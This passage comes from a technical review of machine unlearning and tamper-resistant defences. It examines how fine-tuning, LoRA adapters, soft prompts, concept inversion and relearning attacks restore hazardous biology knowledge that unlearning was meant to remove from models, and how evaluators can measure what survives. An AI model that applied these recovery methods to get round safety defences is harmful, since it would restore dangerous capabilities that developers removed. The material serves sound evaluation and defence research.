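There is little evidence on how well SOPHON resists adapters. In a preliminary experiment, Deng and colleagues applied LoRA to their main image classifier and found that SOPHON remained effective, but they give no accuracy figures and call for a more extensive evaluation. The length of the run could matter a great deal, because the Adam runs described in Section 4 showed no recovery until after the tenth epoch. A short LoRA run could have stopped before any recovery began.

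Tamirisa and colleagues included parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which covers methods such as LoRA, among the 26 attacks they ran on TAR's biology defence. They report that robustness varied for parameter-efficient attacks and for learning rates unlike those in training, and they attribute this to TAR's sensitivity to the attacks it simulates. Accuracy on hazardous biology averaged 35.2% across the 26 attacks. That average could include some complete failures of the defence. For example, if 22 attacks had left accuracy at 29% and four had restored it to 70%, the mean would be about 35%.

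They expect that developers could easily fix such weaknesses by adding the successful attack to those simulated in training, and they give one good example. An earlier version of TAR failed against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on hazardous biology, which restored accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a 64-step version of this attack to the training set, 500-step versions restored accuracy to only 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%.

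The example shows that a patch can withstand much longer attacks of the same kind. Adapters are harder to defend against because the developer has to anticipate, before release, what position, rank and form the attacker will choose. There may also be little room for further training of this sort, because the biology version of TAR had already reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

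### LoRA and full fine-tuning on unlearned models

Che and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. They tested 65 models, made up of eight checkpoints of a Llama model from each of eight unlearning methods and a publicly released TAR model. The fine-tuning attacks were four full runs and five LoRA runs, one of which used only encyclopedia text with no particular connection to biology. They also ran attacks that changed only the text of the prompt.

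Either LoRA or full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Prompts raised the hazardous biology accuracy of the best version from each method to only 27–39%, far below the tampering results in Section 1 for every method except TAR.

However, LoRA and full fine-tuning did not succeed on the same models. Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how their results varied across the 65 models and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than prompt attacks were to attacks on internal activations. A developer therefore can't infer resistance to LoRA from resistance to full fine-tuning, or the reverse. The results of the LoRA run on encyclopedia text were closest to those of pruning and gradient-free prompt attacks.

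TAR held up well, as only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. At least four of the five LoRA attacks therefore did not. This seems more favourable than the varying robustness Tamirisa and colleagues describe, but their attacks ran for 500 steps by default, while Che and colleagues' attacks ran for at most 50. Che and colleagues consider the TAR models' robustness unremarkable because the models could barely hold a conversation.

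According to the paper's abstract, unlearning can be undone in 16 steps or fewer, but several runs in the appendix have 25 or 50. This discrepancy doesn't affect the most striking result, which is that a single step of full fine-tuning on harmless biology papers raised accuracy on hazardous questions by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on such material can teach a model very little, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

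A small adapter can undo unlearning partly because the unlearning may itself have been a small adapter. Che and colleagues used LoRA for three of the eight methods, including ELM and representation rerouting, which pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their old directions. If unlearning changed W to W + BA, an attacker can restore W exactly by adding −BA to the same matrix with another adapter. The attack adapters had the same rank as the representation rerouting adapter, so in principle they could cancel it completely in any matrix that both modified.

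The unlearning adapter for ELM had four times the rank of the attack adapters, so they could not fully cancel it. Even so, the strongest tampering attack brought the ELM model to 71%, slightly above the original model's 70%. An attack only has to reverse the unlearning changes that keep the answers from reaching the output.

### Training only the input

The smallest part an attacker can add to a model is a learned input. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and an attacker with the weights can feed it vectors that correspond to no token. To find useful ones, the attacker freezes the model and trains only the vectors by gradient descent. The result is called a soft prompt. Twenty such vectors of 4,096 numbers each contain 81,920 trainable values, slightly more than a rank-8 adapter on one matrix.

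An image generator can use a learned input too. Stable Diffusion is trained to predict the noise that someone has added to an image, given a text prompt. With the generator frozen, a new word vector v can be trained on a few pictures by minimising

E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c(v))‖²

where xₜ is a picture after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise, ε_θ is the generator's prediction of it, and c(v) is the encoded prompt that contains the new word. Artists and engineers use this method, textual inversion, to give a generator a word for a particular object or style. Using it to recover something that a developer has erased is known as concept inversion.

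Concept inversion threatens erasure because erasure usually changes how the generator responds to a concept's name and related words. Another vector that the developer never tried may still produce the same pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word vector has 768 numbers, far too few to store the details of a painter's style, so if a learned vector works, the ability to paint in that style must have survived in the frozen weights. If the search fails, that is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because gradient descent may not have found a suitable vector.

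The same reasoning applies to soft prompts. Che and colleagues adapted an attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) to train a single perturbation to the embeddings of the fixed sentence that introduces every WMDP biology question. They limited the perturbation's size and trained it on 64 questions that were not in the test. Because the same perturbation had to work for every question, it couldn't encode the answer to any particular one. A second attack perturbed the activations at layer 5 in the same way.

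Across the 65 models, both attacks tended to succeed where prompt attacks did. This is plausible because an ordinary prompt is also a sequence of embedding vectors, so a learned input without a size limit could match any prompt exactly. An ideal soft prompt would therefore do at least as well as the best ordinary prompt. For the ELM model, the best ordinary prompt scores 38%, which by the formula in Section 1 corresponds to knowing about 17% of the answers, compared with 60% for the original model. It is unclear how much more a better search would find.

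Unlike adapters, learned inputs can only act through the defended layers. SpecDef doesn't impede this. But when Che and colleagues applied the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, they changed layers 5, 6 and 7, so a perturbation of the embeddings has to produce activations that survive all three, and a perturbation at layer 5 still has to get through the last two. An adapter above layer 7 could instead modify the activations after the changed layers, and a side network could take its input from below layer 5, where this method has changed nothing.

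## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

When an attacker trains a new component on a hazardous subject, the component can draw knowledge from both the frozen model and the training data. If the resulting model answers 60% of new questions correctly, the score alone does not show how much came from each. The training data can contribute a lot. The reference network of Gao and colleagues had never seen the forgotten class, yet it recognized most images of that class once it had a new classifier. The source matters to an attacker only because it affects the resources the attack needs, since anyone with enough data to teach the subject could also teach it to an undefended model. But a developer who wants to know whether a defence removed any knowledge has to separate the two sources.

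### Why the presence of information means little

Let x be a question, Y its correct answer and z = g(x) the frozen features. The rule from Section 4 that layers can lose information about a label but not add any, known as the data-processing inequality, sets an upper limit:

I(z; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

But this limit is very high. If every question has exactly one correct answer, the question x determines the answer Y, and I(x; Y) equals the full uncertainty about Y, which is 2 bits for four equally common answer letters. Mutual information is this high even though a question does not contain its answer in the everyday sense, because it allows for any function from questions to answers, including a table that lists the answer to every question.

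The features also carry all 2 bits as long as the model never gives identical activations to two questions with different answers. The original model meets this condition, and usually so do a model retrained without the forget set and even a network with random weights. Unlearning could reduce the information below 2 bits only by breaking this condition. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if features preserve all information about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, just as it could from the question text.

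### Information that a given readout can use

A more useful measure has to limit the readout. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of permitted readouts. Let f(y | z) be the probability that readout f gives to answer y when it receives the features, and f(y | ∅) the probability when it receives nothing. Then

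H_V(Y | z) = min E[−log f(Y | z)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = min E[−log f(Y | ∅)]

I_V(z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | z)

where E is the average over questions and each minimum is over the readouts in V. Usable information is the amount by which the features improve the best predictions that V allows. The set must include readouts that ignore the features, which ensures that the value is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information.

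For four-option questions, H_V(Y | ∅) is 2 bits. If the best linear readout always gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, H_V(Y | z) is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, so the features hold 1.49 bits that a linear readout can use.

Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, although a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Layers of a network can do something similar to decryption. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. A linear readout can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0. If the next layer computes the product z₁z₂, the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains that this doesn't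 violate the data-processing inequality, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use. Unlearning might undo such a step. If it deleted the product but left z₁ and z₂ intact, a linear readout would fail again, but a slightly larger, nonlinear readout could recompute the product.

The definition assumes the best readout in V, but an evaluator has to find it from a limited sample. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more flexible sets of readouts. The bound is loose for a dataset the size of WMDP. With 1,000 questions and readouts that give every answer at least 5% probability, the term that doesn't depend on flexibility is already 0.67 bits at 90% confidence, out of a possible 2 bits.

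Even an exact value would not show where the ability came from, since a linear readout may also extract much usable information from a model that never learned the subject. The evaluator needs controls to identify the source.

### Random labels and random weights

Hewitt and Liang devised a control for what a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in English text from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

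A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its high score on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, but dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably raise it.

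This control works because the same words appear in both the training and test text. Most WMDP questions appear only once, so a probe trained on random answers to them would score about 25% on new questions however flexible it was, and the control would always look reassuring. The evaluator has to assign random labels based on something that recurs, such as the topic or the wording of a question template.

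*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning into another run will lead a model to the right answer. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, so they detected more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

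Accuracy on random labels also depends on the features, which makes it harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a learned prompt reached 74.48% on random tags. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Features that clearly identify each word make any set of word tags easier to memorize, although control tasks assume that features can't help with random labels. Hewitt and Liang suspected this effect in ELMo. Linear probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

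*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always gets the same random tag in the control task. Memorizing each word's tag is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. High accuracy on random tags is a useful warning that a probe is too flexible, but subtracting it from the real score does not give the amount of knowledge in the model.

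Another control trains the same readout on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This takes little compute and shows how well the readout can perform using an untrained transformation of the input. But the random network has learned nothing about language, so a model with ordinary knowledge of English and biology but no hazardous knowledge would easily outperform it.

### The excess over a retrained reference

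The most informative comparison is with a retrained reference, which has the same general knowledge but never saw the forget set. The evaluator trains the same readout on the same data for the original, unlearned and reference models. If the resulting accuracies are Aₒ, Aᵤ and Aᵣ, the retained share of the excess over the reference is

R = (Aᵤ − Aᵣ) / (Aₒ − Aᵣ)

This is Jeon and colleagues' index with accuracy in place of mutual information, so 1 again corresponds to the original model and 0 to the reference.

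For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the new-classifier accuracies in Section 4 give these shares for random-label unlearning and NegGrad+:

random-label: (92.5 − 77.4) / (94.0 − 77.4) = 15.1 / 16.6 ≈ 0.91

NegGrad+: (67.1 − 77.4) / (94.0 − 77.4) = −10.3 / 16.6 ≈ −0.62

Random-label unlearning kept about 91% of the advantage that the original model had gained from training on the class, while NegGrad+ kept none. Someone who compared NegGrad+ only with the original might conclude that it had left most of the knowledge in place, because 67.1 is 71% of 94.0.

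Usable information is never negative, so a negative value means that the class was harder for the readout to learn from these features than from those of a network that had never seen the class. One plausible cause of a negative value is damage to the features. NegGrad+ raises the loss on forgotten images, which may mix their features with those of other classes and destroy distinctions that any competent image network would make. Jeon and colleagues call negative values of their index over-unlearning. One method in their CIFAR-10 comparison scored −0.35 and was also two points less accurate than the reference on ordinary test images, which is consistent with some general damage.

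A negative value also does not prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights. It describes one readout at one layer, on the forget set in that experiment, and another layer or readout may do better. The table gives the retained share for three of the methods Gao and colleagues tested, calculated from their classifier accuracies.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-10, 3 classes forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
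|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| SCRUB | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| NegGrad+ | −0.62 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

With three forgotten classes instead of one, the NegGrad+ features were already better than the reference's.

The calculation also requires the original to score clearly higher than the reference. For the forgotten CIFAR-100 class in Section 4, the reference scored higher, so the denominator is negative. NegGrad+ then gets a share of 1.76, as if it had kept the most knowledge, although its 67.2% accuracy is the lowest of the three models. When the reference scores higher than the original or very close to it, the share is meaningless, and the evaluator needs a harder test, such as a smaller training set for the readout.

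For large language models, a retrained reference is rarely available. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern models. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference, but a value of 0 then means only that the two models kept the same amount. For hazardous biology, the models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data come close to a true reference. Other researchers test facts that a model can't have learned, because the facts are invented or the dataset is newer than the model.

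### How many examples the new part needs

Without a reference, the number of training examples can still help tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. A component that only has to connect existing knowledge to the output should improve quickly and then level off, while one that has to learn the subject should keep improving with more examples. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* in which fine-tuning an unlearned model on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples, none of them from the forget set, could not have taught the model the answers to several hundred questions.

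Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, reduce a learning curve to a single number. The evaluator records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, adds up these losses, and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost after training:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − nL

Here n is the number of examples, θᵢ₋₁ is the set of weights after training on the first i − 1 examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If ℓ is measured in bits, excess description length (EDL) is the amount of generally useful information that training has moved from the examples into the weights.

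Suppose two models each train on 628 four-option questions, and both go from a loss of 2 bits per question to 0.5. The first gets there after ten questions, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second improves steadily over all 628, with an average excess of 0.75 bits over its final loss, so its EDL is 471 bits. Both start and finish equally accurate, but the second absorbed about thirty times as much information. With random labels, the loss on new questions stays at 2 bits however long training lasts, and EDL is near zero because there is nothing general to learn.

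A low EDL is not conclusive, though. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that one example can settle many bits of uncertainty if it reveals an underlying rule, and that learning the answer format causes an early drop in loss unrelated to the subject. A high EDL can also mislead, because a defence may slow training without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) raise this objection to measuring relearning time in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They add that nobody has a reliable baseline for how many steps or examples would show that the knowledge was only hidden.

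### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's alternative is to choose facts that give no clue to one another. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the original model would have learned 1949 and its weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards do not depend, in any predictable way, on which year was correct:

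I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U for unlearning and Y for the answer. Y now varies over what the answer might have been, not over a list of questions with fixed answers. The measure therefore concerns what the weights store, and it avoids the problem that a question always determines its own answer.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They randomly split the facts into a set T, which the attacker has, and a set V, which the attacker lacks. The developer applies unlearning to both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and uses it to answer questions about V. If the facts are independent, training on T can't teach the model the facts in V, but it may undo whatever keeps the model from using its knowledge of both sets.

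They applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B with four datasets, training on 628 questions and testing on 157 from each. The first dataset asks for the years of twentieth-century events. The second covers school and professional subjects, with different subject areas in T and V. For the third, they cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 that don't overlap. The fourth pairs invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

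They tested three unlearning methods at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, RMU disturbs the activations for forgotten material, and the third trains the model on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain text and the attack used multiple-choice questions, so the attack did not simply reverse training in the same format. Their measure of success for the attacker is

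recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after the attack / accuracy of the original model on V after the same attack

For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. In one test with the dataset of years, RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after the attack.

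The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because even a model that only guesses has a rate well above zero. Suppose the original model scores 70% after the attack and a model without the facts would score 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then corresponds to 61.6% accuracy, which is 79% of the way from 30% to 70% and so still represents most of the knowledge.

On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate remained high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. For this dataset, Deeb and Roger had a true control, a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score after training on T was 31.2%. Guessing on 157 four-option questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of several runs could easily reach 31.2% by chance, and there is no sign that training on T taught the control the facts in V. If the original model scored around 90%, a recovery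 rate of 35% would be 31.5% accuracy, about the same as the control. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers may therefore have removed nearly all of these facts.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that unlearning can easily reverse it. They therefore warn that testing an unlearning method on facts taught by fine-tuning can make it look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The attack did recover the information with an early version of the dataset, in which a few names appeared twice with different birth years, but it no longer did once the duplicates were removed.

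Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack finds knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until it was 98% accurate. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts could not change. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on other invented birthdays. Training on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The attack also recovered knowledge from a model protected with RepNoise, after a wide search over learning rates and training lengths.

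A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because training on T might do nothing for V if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others. An evaluator can use the same division into T and V for a readout on frozen features, but the readout may miss knowledge that fine-tuning would recover. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models score poorly even though prompts can still get hazardous answers from those models.

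Independence is also hard to guarantee. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which reports similar relearning attacks, assumes that the training data give no direct information about the test questions, but Feng and colleagues found that indirect information can be enough to raise accuracy. They tested Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark with questions about fictitious authors. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others, although it could not have known any of the answers. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset. A model that had forgotten everything would therefore appear to recover knowledge on such a benchmark.

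Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about learned prompts. A 100-token prompt can encode about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that an earlier attack's correct answers on hazardous biology contain about 1,430. This shows only that the prompt had room for the answers. The attack trained the prompt on fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain under 20 bits, so most of what the model got right must have come from somewhere else. However, the attack also used the original model's activations as a target, which could have passed on more information.

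The TOFU result is the more serious problem for tests like Deeb and Roger's, since they had a model without the facts only for the birthdays. Still, correlations alone are unlikely to explain their results on pretrained facts, because training on T would have to bring a model that knew nothing about V almost to the accuracy of one that had always known it.

### Forgotten images that return without new examples

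With small image classifiers, researchers can train a reference model and exclude the forgotten material entirely from the attacker's data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then applied a range of unlearning methods to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. They trained the reference from scratch without those 500 images and also left them out of the attacker's data.

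Siddiqui and colleagues chose the most atypical airplane images, which a network usually classifies correctly only if it has memorized them. Most airplanes look enough like other airplanes that the reference classifies them correctly without having been trained on them, so testing on them would not reveal recovered knowledge. The reference classified just under half of the atypical images correctly.

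Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on the forgotten images to about the same level, which alone would suggest success. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on only the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten images hardly changed for the reference, but it rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers (which changes activations in much the same way as representation rerouting). Because the retained images taught the reference nothing about these particular exceptions, they could not have taught the unlearned networks either, so those networks must have kept the information in their weights.

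The result also held when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. In that version, even adding 100 of the forgotten images to the attacker's training data did not help the reference with the rest. Replacing the retain set with test images the network had never trained on somewhat weakened the recovery, so the original training data seem especially effective at recovering the forgotten images.

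SCRUB failed almost completely here, although its retained share for a single forgotten CIFAR-10 class was −0.15. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in what the network had to forget and in what the attacker trained. Together they show that a method can look thorough on one frozen-feature test and still leave a great deal of knowledge in the weights. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR after SCRUB or circuit breakers, it added no resistance to the attack.

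Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to most methods moving the weights only a short distance from the original network. For SCRUB, accuracy stays high along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights, whereas a region of high loss separates the original from the reference. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted recovery better. The two most resistant methods were ones they designed to resist it. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training on the retain set, and the other rewards distance from the original weights. The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

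## Defences that change the features themselves

If a defence leaves the features intact, a new component can use them, however hard the released weights are to train. To withstand such a component, the defence has to change what the features contain. The natural standard is a model that never had the capability. Write A(g, c, n) for the accuracy on new questions of a component of type c that someone trains on n examples while the features g stay frozen. If gᵤ are the features of the defended model and gᵣ those of a retrained reference, the defence meets the standard when

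A(gᵤ, c, n) ≤ A(gᵣ, c, n)

for every type of component, every number of examples and every layer from which the attacker might take the features. Nobody can check all of these, so each published test covers only a small part of the requirement. Meeting it in full would still leave the attacker something to work with, as the retrained reference in Section 4 did.

### Replacing harmful activations with noise

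RepNoise, one of the defences that fine-tuning overcame in Section 2, tries to remove information at every layer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model to minimise

ℓ₁ + αℓ₂ − βℓ₃

where ℓ₁ is the loss on harmless text, ℓ₃ is the loss on harmful text, and ℓ₂ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. If these activations were pure noise, unrelated to the text, no component trained on them could work. Raising ℓ₃ alone would not achieve this, because the last layers can suppress harmful output while the earlier ones still compute everything it needs.

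In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful questions and answers in six attacks of different strengths, and a classifier scored how harmful the results were from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, a model trained without the noise term between 0.26 and 0.77, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. With RepNoise, accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless tasks as well as the undefended model did.

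Rosati and colleagues also repeated the defence with some layers frozen. Freezing roughly the first ten layers removed the protection completely, while freezing the last twelve made almost no difference. RepNoise therefore depends on changes early in the network, which an attacker who resets only the last layers would leave in place. However, one attack reached 0.67 when they froze only the last layer but 0.13 when they froze the last twelve, which doesn't fit this account. The outcome presumably varies a good deal between training runs, and they report that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings.

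They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell unsafe examples from safe ones, using 15,000 examples, half of them unsafe. The probe was significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original or on a model trained without the noise term. Harmful fine-tuning did not raise its accuracy on either the original or the RepNoise model. This shows that the defence changed the features, but the probe tests whether they distinguish unsafe questions, not whether the model knows the answers. The result is also slightly puzzling, since unsafe examples whose activations all resemble the same noise should be easy to tell from safe ones.

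In a control for the main test, a network with random weights was fine-tuned on 10,000 of the harmful examples and scored between 0.82 and 0.86 because it learned to imitate the text. The RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13 after the same training. Missing information can't explain this difference, since the random network started with none. Something in the RepNoise weights must be hindering training, and an attacker who resets the right layers or trains a module beside them might avoid it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates, more data or harmful questions from a different dataset can defeat the defence even without new components.

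### Tying the classifier to the features

Section 4 described how an image classifier can appear to forget a class by turning one weight vector away from that class's features. Gao and colleagues propose a classifier that cannot do this. They replace the trained weight vectors with the average features of each class,

W = [μ₁, μ₂, …, μ_K]ᵀ

and update the averages as training continues. If the features move, the weight vectors follow, so the network can lose accuracy on a class only by making its features harder to separate from those of other classes.

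They combined this class-mean classifier with five unlearning methods. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes, first for a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features and then for the unlearned model's own output.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class: new classifier, before and after the change | CIFAR-10: own output after the change | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: new classifier, before and after | Tiny-ImageNet: own output after the change |
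|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | 92.5%, 85.7% | 80.7% | 57.8%, 36.6% | 22.2% |
| SalUn | 92.6%, 84.7% | 78.1% | 56.5%, 46.1% | 32.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1%, 68.0% | 54.5% | 54.7%, 53.8% | 41.4% |
| SCRUB | 74.8%, 60.7% | 33.8% | 56.9%, 54.3% | 47.8% |
| UNSIR | 85.3%, 31.2% | 12.9% | 61.1%, 23.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

The change usually removed some information, and in a few cases a great deal. For random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, the retained share defined in Section 6 fell from 0.91 to 0.50. It barely changed for NegGrad+. Gao and colleagues write that their versions consistently leave less information in the features than retraining does, but this is true in only 19 of the 30 comparisons in their results. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 forgotten classes, only UNSIR, of the five methods, fell below the reference.

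The change can bring the forgotten class back in the model's own output. Before it, all of these methods had brought accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0.5% or less. Afterwards, the random-label model classified it correctly 80.7% of the time, so an attacker wouldn't need a new head. UNSIR came closest to both aims, but on Tiny-ImageNet its accuracy on the retained classes fell from 65.5% to 61.3%. The constraint also applies only to the last layer's features, while an attacker can cut the network at an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues suggest extending it to earlier layers in future work.

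### Turning activations in a new direction

*FALCON*, the language-model method from Section 3, changes a single layer. It estimates the mutual information between the activations for forget-set and retain-set text at each layer, then picks the layer where this is lowest, so that the change disturbs ordinary text as little as possible. Next it finds the directions v₁, …, v_K in which the activations vary most and reduces their share in a random vector r:

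r(I − w Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and w sets how much of those directions to remove. Training then pulls the activations for hazardous text towards the resulting direction and pushes them away from the original model's activations. When a step that helps forgetting would harm retention, the method removes the conflicting part.

On a six-billion-parameter Yi model, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 65.4% to 27.7%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 61.8% to 60.3%. An automated search for adversarial prompts raised the biology score to only 28.9% after 2,000 iterations.

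The low logit-lens scores mentioned in Section 3, which held for both the attention and the feed-forward parts of the layers, are weaker evidence. Turning activations away from their old directions should defeat the lens whether or not any information is lost. Suppose the method did nothing except rotate every activation vector h by a fixed rotation R. The model's output matrix would then read the wrong directions and produce nonsense. A new probe with weights Rw would nevertheless give exactly the old predictions, because rotating two vectors together leaves their inner product unchanged:

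(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

*FALCON* probably does more than rotate the features, but only a trained readout could show how much more, and its main experiments don't include one. They don't include a fine-tuning attack either. Because the method edits one layer, the other layers' weights still contain whatever they stored. Re-initializing the edited layer would be an informative test.

### Closing the gates that training uses

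A 2026 proposal acts on both the features and the gradients. In many language models, each unit of a feed-forward layer has a gate, which computes u = w·h from the layer's input h and applies the function φ(u) = uσ(u). The gradient for the gate's weights is

cφ′(u)h

where c depends on the rest of the network. The slope φ′(u) is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10. If u is strongly negative whenever the model reads hazardous text, training on such text hardly moves the gate's weights.

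Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and record which gates' inputs, u, rise. They then train the original model, penalising those gates whenever u exceeds a negative threshold. Two more loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

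The results are mixed. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, Li and colleagues' defended seven-billion-parameter model scored 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the undefended one. But a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method from Section 6, scored 34.8% after the same attack. RMU-treated models can recover most of what they lost, so the attack was probably mild. In another test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on unfamiliar facts about fictitious authors and recorded the highest recall each model reached while its general ability was still nearly intact. The defence reduced this from 50.1% to 27.9% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model but made almost no difference in a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model (98.4% against 98.5%).

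All of these attacks update every weight, so they don't test the defence against reset layers, adapters or readouts. There is some reason to expect less protection in those cases, because a readout on h receives gradients that never pass through the gate, and a re-initialized feed-forward layer starts with new gates that are mostly open. The penalty does affect later features, because a unit with u = −10 outputs only about −0.0005 and so passes almost nothing on. That would hinder a component attached higher up, but h itself still carries the same information as before, unless the other loss terms have changed it. The penalty also closes the gates only partly. In a two-billion-parameter model, the average slope of the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text.

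Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the attacked model keeps most of its general ability. This rule makes sense for full fine-tuning, which can ruin a model, but an attacker who uses a detachable module can always restore the original abilities by removing the module.

### Editing the layers where facts are looked up

The methods so far act on all hazardous text at once. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) instead look for the weights that supply a specific fact. When a language model completes a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, certain feed-forward layers first add the sport to the activations for the athlete's name. Later parts of the network extract it and turn it into an answer. The usual methods for locating a fact pick out the components with the largest effect on the output, which tend to be the ones that extract the fact. Editing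 those components can change the answer while the sport remains in the activations.

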